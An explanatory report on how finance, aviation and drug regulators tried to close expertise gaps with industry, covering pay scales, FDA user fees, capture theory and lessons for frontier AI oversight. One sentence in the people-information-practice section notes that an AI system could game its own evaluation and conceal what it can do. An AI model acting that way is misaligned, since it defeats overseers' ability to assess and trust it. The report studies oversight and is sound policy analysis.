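# How finance, aviation and drug regulators tried to close expertise gaps with industry, and what transfers to frontier AI

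## What is an expertise gap between an overseer and an industry?

An expertise gap is the difference between what an overseer's staff can judge for themselves and what the specialists at the firms it oversees know. Governments set up overseers to supervise, certify or approve technical work that can hurt many people when it goes wrong, such as the work of banks, aircraft makers and drug companies. This report uses "overseer" for all such public bodies, whatever their names or powers, including the government institutes that now test advanced AI models.

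Some gap is normal. An aircraft maker's engineers may spend ten years on one design, while the officials who certify it also have other designs to review, so nobody expects the officials to know as much about it. The gap becomes a problem when a safety decision depends on a question that only the firm can answer, and the overseer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

In finance, aviation and medicine the main overseers are these:

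- The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations.
- The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also supervises the parent companies of banks and some state-chartered banks.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices US securities markets and the brokers who trade on them.
- The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States.
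- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale in the United States.
- The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission then grants or refuses the licence.

### What an overseer has to judge

A bank's trading desk may hold thousands of positions at once. The bank uses a statistical model to estimate how much the desk could lose and, with its supervisor's permission, can use the same model to work out how much capital it must hold to absorb losses. The SEC let the major US investment banks do this from 2004, in one of several decisions that the legal scholar James Kwak examined in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Suppose the model predicts a loss of no more than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. The supervisor has to check how the bank got that number, including whether the data came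 from a calm stretch of years and whether the model assumes that shares and bonds will not all fall together. The bank has a reason to prefer an underestimate, because it lets the bank hold less capital.

In a modern airliner, flight-control software reads sensors and moves surfaces on the wings and tail. The FAA must judge what the software will do when a sensor gives a false reading, how soon the pilots will notice, and whether they will respond correctly in the seconds they have. The answers depend on code and wiring, but also on training and how people behave in a noisy cockpit.

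After a drug trial, a company may report that patients on its drug did better than patients on a placebo. Reviewers at the FDA or the EMA have to decide whether chance could explain the difference, what happened to the patients who dropped out, and whether the company measured something patients care about, such as how long they live, rather than just a laboratory reading. They also have to consider harms that the trial was too small to reveal. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of including even one case.

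### People, information and practice

The gap has three parts, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

An overseer may have too few skilled people. According to the OCC's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, at the end of September 2025 the agency supervised 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, with about $16.7 trillion in total assets. It had the equivalent of 3,482 full-time staff that year and expected to have 2,767 the next, a fifth fewer. These totals include all staff, so the number who could analyze a trading model must be much smaller. The shortage looks worse for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a warning of "a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise" in the United States, and cites uncompetitive pay as an obstacle to hiring and keeping specialists.

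An overseer may also have skilled staff but lack information. Firms hold the test results, source code and internal emails, and an overseer sees what the law lets it ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the extreme case of AI systems that developers run only inside their own companies. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which of these systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. To show that a developer falls under its authority, a regulator may need facts such as the amount of computing power used in training, but it cannot demand those facts until it has established that authority. Legislators can solve this problem by making developers come forward, as New York has done by requiring large developers to file disclosure statements.

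But disclosure only helps an overseer that can use the information. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction for lawsuits over AI, separating problems of access to a model and its data from problems of expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure, which get less attention. Lawsuits differ from supervision, but a supervisor with all the documents and no one to run the tests would be in much the same position as a plaintiff who has access to a model but lacks the expertise to examine it.

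The remaining part is hands-on practice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished interactional expertise, which is enough to hold a serious conversation with specialists, from contributory expertise, which is enough to do the work. An official who has never written flight-control code can learn to discuss it with engineers and follow their explanations, but will find it harder to notice what an explanation leaves out, or to know which shortcuts people take when a deadline is close. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which starts to become inadequate as systems become more opaque. The paper also raises a difficulty specific to AI: the usual remedies for missing information lose most of their effectiveness once a system can game its own evaluation and conceal what it can do, which a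 drug cannot.

### Capture

An overseer that depends on an industry for money, staff or knowledge may start to favour the industry's interests in its decisions. This bias is called capture, and it takes material, cultural and informational forms.

Material capture works through self-interest. Kwak lists the usual channels: an overseer may depend on firms for funding, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the overseer, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Funding by firms is fairly common. Banks, for example, supply about 94% of the OCC's money through assessments. This makes the OCC financially dependent on the banks it oversees, but does not prove that its officials yield to them.

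In cultural capture, officials come to see the world as the industry does and sincerely believe that what suits the firms suits the public. This can happen without any self-interest. Kwak traces it to identity, status and relationships, because people adopt the views of those they see as their own kind, look up to or know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new US consumer protection bureau. An executive from out of town introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," said the person, who worked for the agency that supervised the bank.

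Part of the case for these mechanisms comes from laboratory games. In one that Kwak cites, experimenters labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Making offers in a game is very different from writing a rule on bank capital. Kwak also grants that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined the outcome.

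Informational capture works through the information an overseer receives. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term narrowly to mean using excessive information to gain control over rulemaking. US law requires an agency to consider everything that interested parties submit, so a well-funded firm can overwhelm the agency's staff with comments, memoranda and technical detail, while poorer groups run out of time and money and drop out. This can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when no party intends to manipulate anything. Moritz von Knebel's policy brief *Bridging the Expertise Gap* also uses the term for the opposite tactic, in which firms provide only the evidence that suits them.

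All of this makes capture easy to allege. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people allege it far too readily. Under their stricter test, someone who claims capture should give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately brought about that shift. Showing that a firm gains from a rule, or has a motive to want it, is not enough. They accept that this test will miss some real cases.

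An episode in Kwak's chapter shows how hard the test is to meet. In the 1990s a Californian sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the OCC proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which meant that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, would apply. The bank won in the Supreme Court. The OCC's move helped the bank, but one can argue in good faith that sparing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules makes credit cheaper for everyone, and the OCC may simply have read the statute that way.

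An expertise gap can also tilt decisions when the regulator hasn't been captured in the strict sense. The political scientist Nolan McCarty modeled this in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In his model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what each policy would lead to, but the agency can learn this only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. The more complex the field, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm also puts less into regulating itself, because it fears that the agency will use that work for its own ends.

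This theory does not establish what happens at any real agency, but it explains why honest officials may not be enough. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter point out that the right remedy depends on the cause of the problem. Splitting an industry among several overseers might stop any one of them from colluding with it. But if the problem is that the overseers do not understand the industry, the split could leave each with less capacity and more need of insiders' help.

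### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture is a matter of degree. Weak capture makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation or a new regulator.

Moss and Carpenter express this as the public's net benefit, *B* − *K* − *C*, where *B* is the benefits of a regulation, *K* is its costs and *C* is the loss that capture causes. Capture is weak if the net benefit stays above the minimum that makes the regulation worth having, and strong if it falls below. Suppose the benefits are 100, the costs are 40 and the minimum is zero. Capture that causes a loss of 30 is weak because the public still gains 30, while capture that causes a loss of 70 is strong because it leaves the public 10 worse off. For real regulations, people have to estimate these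 numbers and will disagree about every one of them.

The sum measures harm to the public, regardless of the overseer's motives. An overseer could try to please the industry in everything and still be only weakly captured if the public came out ahead. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most agencies are weakly captured at worst. If they are right, the risk of capture alone is a poor reason to reject a remedy for the expertise gap. An overseer that understands the trading model may serve the public better than a stricter one that doesn't, even if it is somewhat friendlier to the industry, though it is hard to determine how much friendlier it can be before the public is worse off.

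### The dilemma, and the remedies

The people who know most about a trading model or a flight-control system usually learned it in the industry, and many of those who join an overseer later go back. This permanent movement of staff between overseers and the firms they oversee is usually called the revolving door. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. He thinks the officials and the industry's representatives are the same people at different points in their careers. Whether such ties make officials more lenient is an empirical question. Either way, von Knebel argues that AI regulators need industry expertise to do their job, and that seeking it exposes them to capture.

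The obvious remedies have drawbacks. An overseer that keeps its distance from the industry remains ignorant of it. One that bars its staff from taking industry jobs after they leave, even for a year or two, may deter good candidates from applying. McCarty, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter discuss, would like overseers of complex fields to develop training and career paths that depend less on the industry. That would help, but it is unlikely to happen fast enough for a technology that changes every few months.

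Overseers have tried seven main remedies for this gap. Some build expertise inside the overseer, some borrow it from elsewhere, and some leave it with the firm and check the result.

| Remedy | How it works | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Special pay scale | A legal exemption lets the overseer pay more than the ordinary civil service grades | Build |
| User fee | Firms pay a charge that funds the overseer's review of their products | Build |
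| In-house laboratory | The overseer owns and staffs its own research or testing facility | Build |
| Secondment | A specialist works for the overseer for a while and keeps a job, or a right to return, somewhere else | Borrow |
| Shared network of assessors | National agencies supply teams to assess medicines for the EMA, each under a committee member known as the rapporteur | Borrow |
| Checks on internal models | A bank builds its own risk model, and its supervisor sets conditions and compares past forecasts with what then happened (backtesting) | Check |
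| Delegation | The FAA authorises outside people or organisations, known as designees, to make certification findings for it; many work for the manufacturer | Check |

The types overlap somewhat. A user fee brings in money, but the overseer still has to find people to hire with it. An overseer can also borrow expertise from outside industry, as the EMA does with assessors from other public bodies.

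Checking a firm's work takes skill, even though it seems to demand the least from an overseer of any way around the gap, because the firm does most of the work. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, includes "effective challenge" of models in good practice for banks. The challengers need enough expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A supervisor who relies on that process has to be able to tell a real challenge from one the bank staged just to have it on record.

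## Do special pay scales bring specialists into oversight?

The US government pays most of its white-collar staff on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades of ten steps each, plus a supplement for local labour costs. Title 5 of the US Code, which covers the civil service, sets the rules and caps this pay. *Salary Table 2026-DCB*, the Office of Personnel Management's table for the Washington area, lists the cap as $197,200. In that area, staff in grade 15, the top grade, reach the cap at the sixth step, so the last four steps bring no rise. Without the cap, the tenth step would pay about $220,000.

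The largest group of overseers with special pay scales is in finance. Congress created most of their exemptions from the pay cap after an agency had tried to avoid the cap without permission.

### The savings-and-loan crisis

Until 1989 the Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated savings and loan associations (S&Ls), which took deposits and lent mainly on family homes. It paid its examiners less than other federal banking regulators did. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives average examiners' salaries for 1984 as $24,775 at the Bank Board, $30,764 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve Board. The Bank Board struggled to hire qualified examiners, and the S&Ls regularly recruited its experienced ones, which left few people to train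 newcomers.

This mattered little while S&Ls held fixed-rate mortgages. In the early 1980s legislators let them enter new lines of business, and some bought casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms. Many more made risky loans to property developers. Examiners who had learned to check whether an S&L followed the rules now had to judge whether its loans were any good. The cleanup cost about $160 billion.

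It is hard to say how much of that was due to pay. Better examiners might have spotted the bad loans sooner, but they could not have closed the lenders. At the end of 1984 the insurance fund for S&Ls had reserves of $5.6 billion, too little to shut even the firms that were insolvent under the Bank Board's own lenient accounting rules. When the Bank Board tried to crack down, the industry, the administration and key members of Congress fought it.

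In 1985 the Bank Board solved its pay problem by transferring its examiners to the 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which were outside the federal limits on pay and staffing. But the regional banks belonged to the S&Ls that the staff examined. According to the FDIC, examiners had long suspected, even before the move, that the well-paid supervisors at the regional banks were friends of the industry.

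A year later it set up a separate office to oversee the examiners, also outside the pay cap. The S&L system already had other units outside it. *Federal Pay* (1987), a fact sheet from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), reported that 171 people in six banking organizations earned more than the $86,200 paid to a cabinet secretary. About half of them worked for the Federal Reserve Banks. The chairman of the Bank Board, whose pay was capped, earned $73,600. The unit that sold failed S&Ls' property had set its chief executive's salary at $250,000, with the Bank Board's approval, after a search firm surveyed comparable jobs.

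GAO's *B-226708, Sep 6, 1988*, a legal decision written for a Senate subcommittee chairman, concluded that the Bank Board had acted improperly in creating three of these units. The Bank Board appointed the director of the office that oversaw the examiners, prescribed the office's functions and approved its budget. GAO did not accept that the Bank Board could create and completely control an office, then claim that its staff worked for someone else. It did not object to the transfer of the examiners themselves. GAO was at least as worried about ethics as about salaries, because the units' employees were also treated as exempt from the federal conflict-of-interest laws.

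The three units employed more than 500 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal*. Bank Board officials warned that putting them back under the cap could be devastating. In a follow-up decision, *B-226708.3, Dec 12, 1988*, GAO explained that it had no way to recover the pay above the cap, partly because the assessments that funded two of the units never passed through the Bank Board's accounts. The employees owed nothing back because nobody had formally appointed them to the civil service.

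### The comparability rule

In August 1989 Congress abolished the Bank Board in the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which also set explicit rules on pay. GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007), a study of ten regulators, reports that the agencies could set their own pay, but section 1206 required six of them, including the OCC and the FDIC, to tell each other and Congress what they paid and to "seek to maintain comparability". Five of the six also had to seek comparability with the Federal Reserve Board. The Federal Reserve Board has no such duty, but agreed to share its pay figures.

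The SEC stayed on ordinary federal pay until 2002, when Congress passed the Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act. This "pay parity" law lets the SEC set its own pay scale and requires it to seek comparability with the banking agencies. Those agencies don't have to seek comparability with the SEC. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, came under similar rules that year. It found that its pay lagged the FIRREA agencies' by 25% and raised base pay by 20% for eligible staff.

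Congress never defined comparability. The FDIC aimed to keep its pay ranges within 10% of the FIRREA agencies' average, while the Farm Credit Administration used the average rate that other financial regulators paid. In 2006 the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had taken over the supervision of S&Ls, added 46.7% to base pay in San Francisco, and the OCC added 28%. These supplements show how loosely the rule worked, though not which agency paid more overall, because base pay also varied. Officials told GAO that the aim had never been identical pay packages.

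### Aviation and medicines

The FAA's exemption covers almost its whole workforce. In an appropriations act passed in late 1995, Congress told the agency to write its own personnel system, free of most of title 5. The new system took effect in April 1996 and let the FAA set its own pay bands. However, nobody at the agency may receive more basic pay than its Administrator, a political appointee on a government salary. An FAA software specialist can therefore be outside the General Schedule and still face a cap that isn't tied to what aircraft makers pay.

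The FDA's exemptions apply to particular jobs. Title 42 of the US Code lets the FDA's parent department hire scientists as special consultants or fellows outside the usual civil service rules. Section 3072 of the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), which is better suited to permanent reviewers, also lets the FDA appoint outstanding candidates to scientific, technical and professional posts that support the review of medical products. The FDA can pay these appointees up to the President's salary of $400,000. Drug companies' fees help pay for review staff.

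The FDA's approach costs less because the agency can save its highest offers for specialists it could not otherwise hire, such as some statisticians. But two FDA employees may earn very different amounts for similar work. The financial regulators mostly avoid this disparity by moving everyone to a higher scale, including people whose skills are not scarce.

### What an exemption is worth

Take a senior specialist in Washington, at grade 14 of the General Schedule. The ordinary range in 2026 is $143,913 to $187,093.

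Band VI, one of the two bands in which the OCC places its economists, is about level with grade 14, since OCC's *NBE/BE (LB Field Examiner) with emphasis in Operational Risk, NB-0570-VI*, a vacancy notice, requires a year's experience at band V or grade 13. OCC's *National Bank Examiner (Problem Bank Specialist), NB-570-VI* (2026) lists a pay range of $135,550 to $251,879 for another band VI job, in Washington. The SEC has its own grade 14, and SEC's *Financial Management Specialist* (2026) lists a range of $151,597 to $256,833 for a Washington job in that grade.

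Banks do not publish such scales for their quantitative analysts, who build models of trading and risk and receive much of their pay as bonuses. Рough estimates of their pay therefore have to come from research on the whole industry. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (Philippon and Reshef, 2012) compared the pay of finance workers with that of similarly educated workers in other industries over a century. The two groups earned the same until 1990. By 2006, finance workers earned 50% more on average, and top executives in finance earned 250% more.

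Adding 50% to the grade 14 range gives about $216,000 to $281,000.

| Job | Bottom of range | Top of range |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule, grade 14 | $143,913 | $187,093 |
| OCC, band VI | $135,550 | $251,879 |
| SEC, grade 14 | $151,597 | $256,833 |
| Bank quantitative analyst (rough estimate) | $216,000 | $281,000 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low for a good modeler at a large bank. It assumes that jobs outside finance pay the same as federal jobs, and it uses a 2006 premium averaged over everyone in the industry, including branch staff.

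Even so, the exemption helps at the top of the range, where the SEC pays 37% more than the General Schedule and closes about three-quarters of the estimated gap with the bank. At the bottom it closes about a tenth, and the OCC's range starts below the ordinary grade. The special scales therefore do most for people who are very experienced or stay a long time. According to the SEC's *Compensation Overview*, the agency sets starting pay by experience, and most recruits start below the maximum for their grade. The SEC also caps pay at $289,400 for staff below senior officer.

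The large pay gap between regulators and the financial industry opened after FIRREA passed in 1989. Philippon and Reshef estimate that finance still paid no premium then, and the law's drafters were mostly fixing a gap between the Bank Board and other agencies. In an earlier version of the research, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), Philippon and Reshef attributed 30% to 50% of the recent pay differential to rents, meaning pay above what the workers' skills would command elsewhere. A specialist who leaves a bank gives up the rent as well as the return on skill, so an overseer may have to offer more than the skill alone would seem to justify, or find recruits who want something other than money. Reshef told the University of Virginia that regulators' salaries have to be competitive with private-sector wages.

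### Who pays

An agency that is allowed to pay more also needs the money to do so. The OCC is funded by assessments on banks, and it announces the charges itself. Its *Office of the Comptroller of the Currency Fees and Assessments* (2025) set out what banks would owe from January 2026. If the OCC needs more expensive specialists, it can build their salaries into the charge without asking Congress to take the money from another program. The cost to banks is also small. Hiring 100 specialists at $70,000 a year more than ordinary federal pay, roughly the difference at the top of the SEC's grade 14, would add $7 million a year. That is trivial when spread over banks with trillions of dollars in assets, but it would be conspicuous in the budget of a small agency funded by appropriations.

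An overseer needs legal permission to pay higher salaries as well as the money to do so. In 1987 the FDIC was already funded from outside the federal budget, but title 5 still limited its top salaries.

The SEC is allowed to use a special pay scale, but Congress controls how much it spends. When GAO followed up its 2007 recommendations, it found that declining budgets had kept the SEC from making pay distinctions for three years. The pay system was meant to reward the best people, but essentially everyone who met expectations got the same percentage rise. Tight funding also led the SEC to freeze hiring at the start of fiscal 2024, more than a year before the government-wide freeze of 2025.

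Banks cannot refuse to pay the OCC's assessments, so the assessments threaten its independence less than voluntary contributions would. But a national bank can stop paying them by switching to a state charter, which gives the OCC some financial reason to keep its banks content.

### What the 2007 study can show

GAO's study comes closest to testing whether the special scales worked. GAO reviewed the ten agencies' pay systems and salary surveys, interviewed officials, and used the government's central personnel file to trace staff from fiscal 1990 to 2006. It counted a move between regulators if the file showed a voluntary transfer out of one and a start at another within 25 days. The file has no data on the Federal Reserve Board, so the tracing covered only the other nine agencies.

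They were looking partly for poaching. An agency that can raise salaries may fill its posts with another agency's examiners, and the government then pays more for the same people. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that the Bank Board had built up its staff outside the cap partly by hiring examiners away from the other banking agencies. Congress wrote the comparability rule to stop agencies from competing for the same employees.

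GAO found very little movement between regulators. In the busiest year, 1991, 97 people moved out of a combined staff of 19,796, and in the quietest, 1997, 16 moved out of 15,400. Examiners moved most often, at about 12 a year. Of the 15,627 people who moved or resigned over the whole period, 13,433 (86%) resigned from the federal government altogether. That count excludes retirements. Overall attrition declined gradually.

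So the poaching objection looks weak, at least among agencies that the rule covers. It is less clear whether the rule caused the low numbers. GAO wrote only that they "may be an indication" that it was working, and some officials said they believed it helped. Examiners may also stay put because they know one kind of institution or don't want to relocate. The study doesn't cover poaching from agencies still on the General Schedule, because GAO traced people leaving the financial regulators, not those joining them.

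The study also cannot show that higher pay kept people from leaving. The personnel data begin in fiscal 1990, just after FIRREA passed, so there is no earlier period to compare with. GAO did not compare the regulators with similar agencies that stayed on ordinary pay. The SEC moved from ordinary pay to its own scale in 2002, which would have allowed a before-and-after comparison, but GAO did not use it to estimate the effect of pay. Nobody knew where most of those who left had gone. The personnel data cover only the executive branch, so they do not distinguish an examiner who left for a bank from one who stopped working. The agencies told GAO that they did not track former staff, although they named private firms as their main competitors for employees.

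Attrition fell in the same years that Philippon and Reshef found the finance premium rising from nothing to 50%, which is modest evidence in favour of the special scales. If regulators had simply been losing staff to higher industry pay, departures should have risen. But the totals count a model specialist and a clerk equally, so they could hide a steady loss of the few people who understood derivatives.

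### Departures in 2025

More recent audits show that a pay scale can do little when a government wants a smaller workforce. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026) reports that 871 people, about 18% of the staff, left the SEC in fiscal 2025. Most took an offer to leave: 430 accepted early retirement or a separation payment, and 169 took deferred resignation, which put them on paid leave until the end of September. The SEC says it dismissed nobody in response to the administration's orders. By January 2026 it had about 4,000 employees, fewer than its average in any year since 2014.

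Only 272 people, about 5.5% of the workforce, left in other ways, though some who took the payments would probably have gone anyway. The division that oversees mutual funds and investment advisers lost 24% of its staff, and the one that supplies economic and data analysis lost 12%. Of the 61 employees GAO interviewed, who were not a representative sample, 33 said that departing colleagues had taken unique knowledge or specific expertise with them.

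Other well-paid regulators, including the OCC, also shrank. The consumer protection bureau whose early days Kwak described also pays above the General Schedule. Its managers planned to cut about 88% of the workforce and 90% of the supervision division, according to PYMNTS, a trade publication reporting on another GAO audit. Agencies on ordinary pay also had heavy losses. beSpacific's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), which reproduces a GAO summary, reports nearly 378,000 departures from major agencies in 2025 and about 127,000 hires.

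These departures are poor evidence on whether high salaries attract specialists in normal times, because the government was paying people to leave. They are relevant, though, to how long an agency keeps its expertise. A senior examiner who may have taken ten years to train can quickly accept a buyout, and the agency cannot use its higher salaries to replace her during a hiring freeze. By July 2025, the SEC had requested exemptions from the freeze for only 18 positions, nine of which were two-year fellowships for accountants.

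## What did drug companies' fees buy the FDA's scientific review?

In the 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers, and overdue applications for new drugs piled up. The median review took 26.6 months before Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, a study of the 1,355 new products the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. More than 70% of new medicines were approved in another country first, the industry group PhRMA told FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025).

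Congress was reluctant to use taxes to pay for more FDA reviewers. Drug companies had long resisted paying fees to fund them, partly because they expected Congress to use the fees as an excuse to cut the agency's budget.

### The bargain of 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA), companies pay fees that the FDA may spend only on drug review and closely related work. In exchange, the FDA commits to performance goals, which it negotiates with the industry before each five-year renewal of the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* explains.

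Most of these goals are deadlines. At the first renewal, in 1997, the goal for a standard review became 10 months, while the goal for priority reviews stayed at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). For wholly new drugs, the review period now starts about 60 days after the company applies, so the targets are effectively 12 and eight months from the application. The FDA aims to meet its deadlines for 90% of applications. It can meet a deadline by turning a drug down, and it often does. Preliminary figures show that it approved 68% of the standard applications from fiscal 2024 at the first attempt.

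Congress also has to keep up its own funding. In fiscal 2025 the FDA could spend the fees only if it put at least $287.6 million of public money into drug review, the amount it spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation. It put in $399.0 million, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress*, so Congress could have cut more than a quarter of its contribution without breaking the rule. The floor rises with inflation but not with the program's growth, so it could not stop the public share from shrinking.

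Fees could distort reviews if the FDA earned more by approving drugs, but the law mostly prevents this. A company that applies for approval of a new drug using clinical data pays when it applies ($4.3 million in fiscal 2025), whatever the FDA later decides. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product, about $404,000 in 2025, which is meant to supply 80% of all fee income. A formula in the law sets the total in advance, and the FDA divides it among the expected payers, so one more approved drug makes everyone's share slightly smaller rather than increasing the total.

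The FDA does depend on the industry as a whole, because the fee program expires every five years. A company cannot withhold a fee to punish the agency for rejecting a drug, but if the industry disliked the FDA's performance, it could ask Congress to change the program's terms or let the program expire.

### What the money bought

Drug companies' fees brought the FDA nearly $30 million in 1993, according to Advisory Board (2020), a health-care research firm. *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* (Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2020) gives a yearly average of $66 million for 1993 to 1997, rising to $820 million for 2013 to 2017. By 2018, fees paid about 80% of the salaries of the staff who review new drugs.

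| | Around the time of the Act | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee income | Nearly $30 million (1993) | $1.458 billion |
| Fees as a share of drug review spending | 7% (1993) | 77% |
| Drug review staff, full-time equivalents | About 1,300 (1992) | 5,153 |
| Median time to approval | 26.6 months (before the Act) | 8 months (priority), 12 months (standard) |

The staff figures include managers, lawyers and support staff as well as scientists. The approval times for 2025 come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. They are still provisional and are measured slightly differently from the older figure.

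In 2003, Daniel Carpenter, whose test for capture appears earlier, and other colleagues found that review speed depended most on the number of staff, whoever paid for them. So Congress could probably have sped up reviews about as much with tax money instead of fees.

Faster reviews also shortened only the last stage of bringing a drug to market. Darrow and colleagues found that the time from the start of human testing to approval stayed at about eight years throughout the period they studied, while the FDA's review time fell from more than three years to less than one.

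### Inside a review

The FDA gives each new drug to a team. A physician judges whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and a statistician checks the evidence for both. A toxicologist reads the animal studies, a clinical pharmacologist works out how the body handles different doses, and chemists examine how the company makes the drug and keeps it stable. A project manager keeps the review on schedule. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. Reviewing a wholly new drug or a biologic takes an average of 7,849 staff hours, nearly four years of one person's work.

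The company sends the team its trial plans, reports and conclusions. It also sends the data on each patient: which treatment they got, their test results at each visit, what side effects they had, and when and why they left the trial. An FDA statistician can use these files to redo the company's analysis instead of just reading it.

She usually begins by rerunning the analysis the company promised before the trial started, to check that she gets the same answer. She then looks for places where the company departed from its plan, such as a new main outcome or a group of patients it left out. After that, she changes the assumptions to see whether the result still holds.

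Suppose a company gives 200 patients its drug and 200 a placebo. Forty drop out of the drug group and ten out of the placebo group. Among those who finish, 100 of 160 improve on the drug (62.5%) and 95 of 190 on the placebo (50%), a difference that chance would rarely produce. But patients may have dropped out because the drug made them ill or didn't help. If the statistician counts every dropout as a failure, the rates become 50% and 47.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company might mention the dropouts in its report and still present the first comparison as the result.

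Reanalysis makes reviewers more independent because a reviewer who has only a report can question only the choices she can see in it. In 2000 the medical journal JAMA published a trial in which the painkiller celecoxib seemed to cause fewer ulcers and ulcer complications than two older drugs over six months. The FDA's reviewers also had longer-term results, which doctors who relied on the journal had no way of knowing about. The advantage had largely disappeared in those results, and the agency kept the ulcer warning on the label.

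FDA statisticians have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise, because they do the same work as the company's statisticians on the same data. Few other overseers can check as much of a firm's reasoning themselves.

Even so, the FDA's reviewers can analyze only the trial the company ran. If the company tested the drug against a weak rival or stopped following patients after 12 weeks, no statistical method will recover the missing evidence. The FDA tries to prevent such problems by advising companies on their trials beforehand, and it now receives more than 4,500 requests for meetings a year. This advice improves trials, but reviewers may later have to judge a design that they or their colleagues helped shape.

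### Outside advisers

For difficult decisions, the FDA can also consult an advisory committee of outside physicians, statisticians and other specialists, usually with a patient or consumer representative. The committee hears from the company and the FDA's reviewers in public, then votes. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, reports that the FDA usually follows these votes, and that when it doesn't, it is usually more cautious than the committee.

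The FDA does not have to follow its advisory committees, though. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease that had succeeded in one large trial and failed in another. The FDA's own statistician thought the evidence did not show that it worked. Ten committee members said the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence, one was uncertain and none said it could. The FDA approved the drug seven months later because it reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The statistician had been free to reach his own conclusion, but his superiors decided whether to approve the drug.

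### Did deadlines make drugs less safe?

The best-known evidence against the bargain is a 2008 study in the New England Journal of Medicine by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. According to Harvard Magazine, they examined approval times for all the new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and found that once there were deadlines, approvals began to bunch up just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to leave the market for safety reasons or to acquire a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning.

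The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near a deadline is normal and is weak evidence that anyone rushed.

Carpenter admitted that the FDA had found mistakes in his study. He corrected them and added newer data, and the pattern remained. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised data for 1993 to 2005, 15% of the 88 deadline drugs had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or a black-box warning, compared with 5% of the other 226. Carpenter also said that the FDA's records contained errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

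The threefold difference is based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. The argument over dates in old files mattered so much because if four of the 13 turned out to belong in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could explain the gap.

The bunching of approvals just before deadlines shows that deadlines changed when the FDA decided, but not that they made its decisions worse. Reviewers may approve an easy drug early and spend all the available time on one with a worrying side effect. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have more problems later even if nobody had hurried.

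The economist Mary Olson avoided part of this difficulty by studying the length of reviews instead. In a 2002 study of drugs approved in the first half of the 1990s, and again in a larger study in 2008, she found that the FDA received more reports of serious side effects after approval for drugs it had reviewed faster, adjusting for differences between drugs. Her findings also support Carpenter's worry, but these reports are a crude measure because doctors send in only a fraction of the cases they see and may report more about a drug that is new or in the news.

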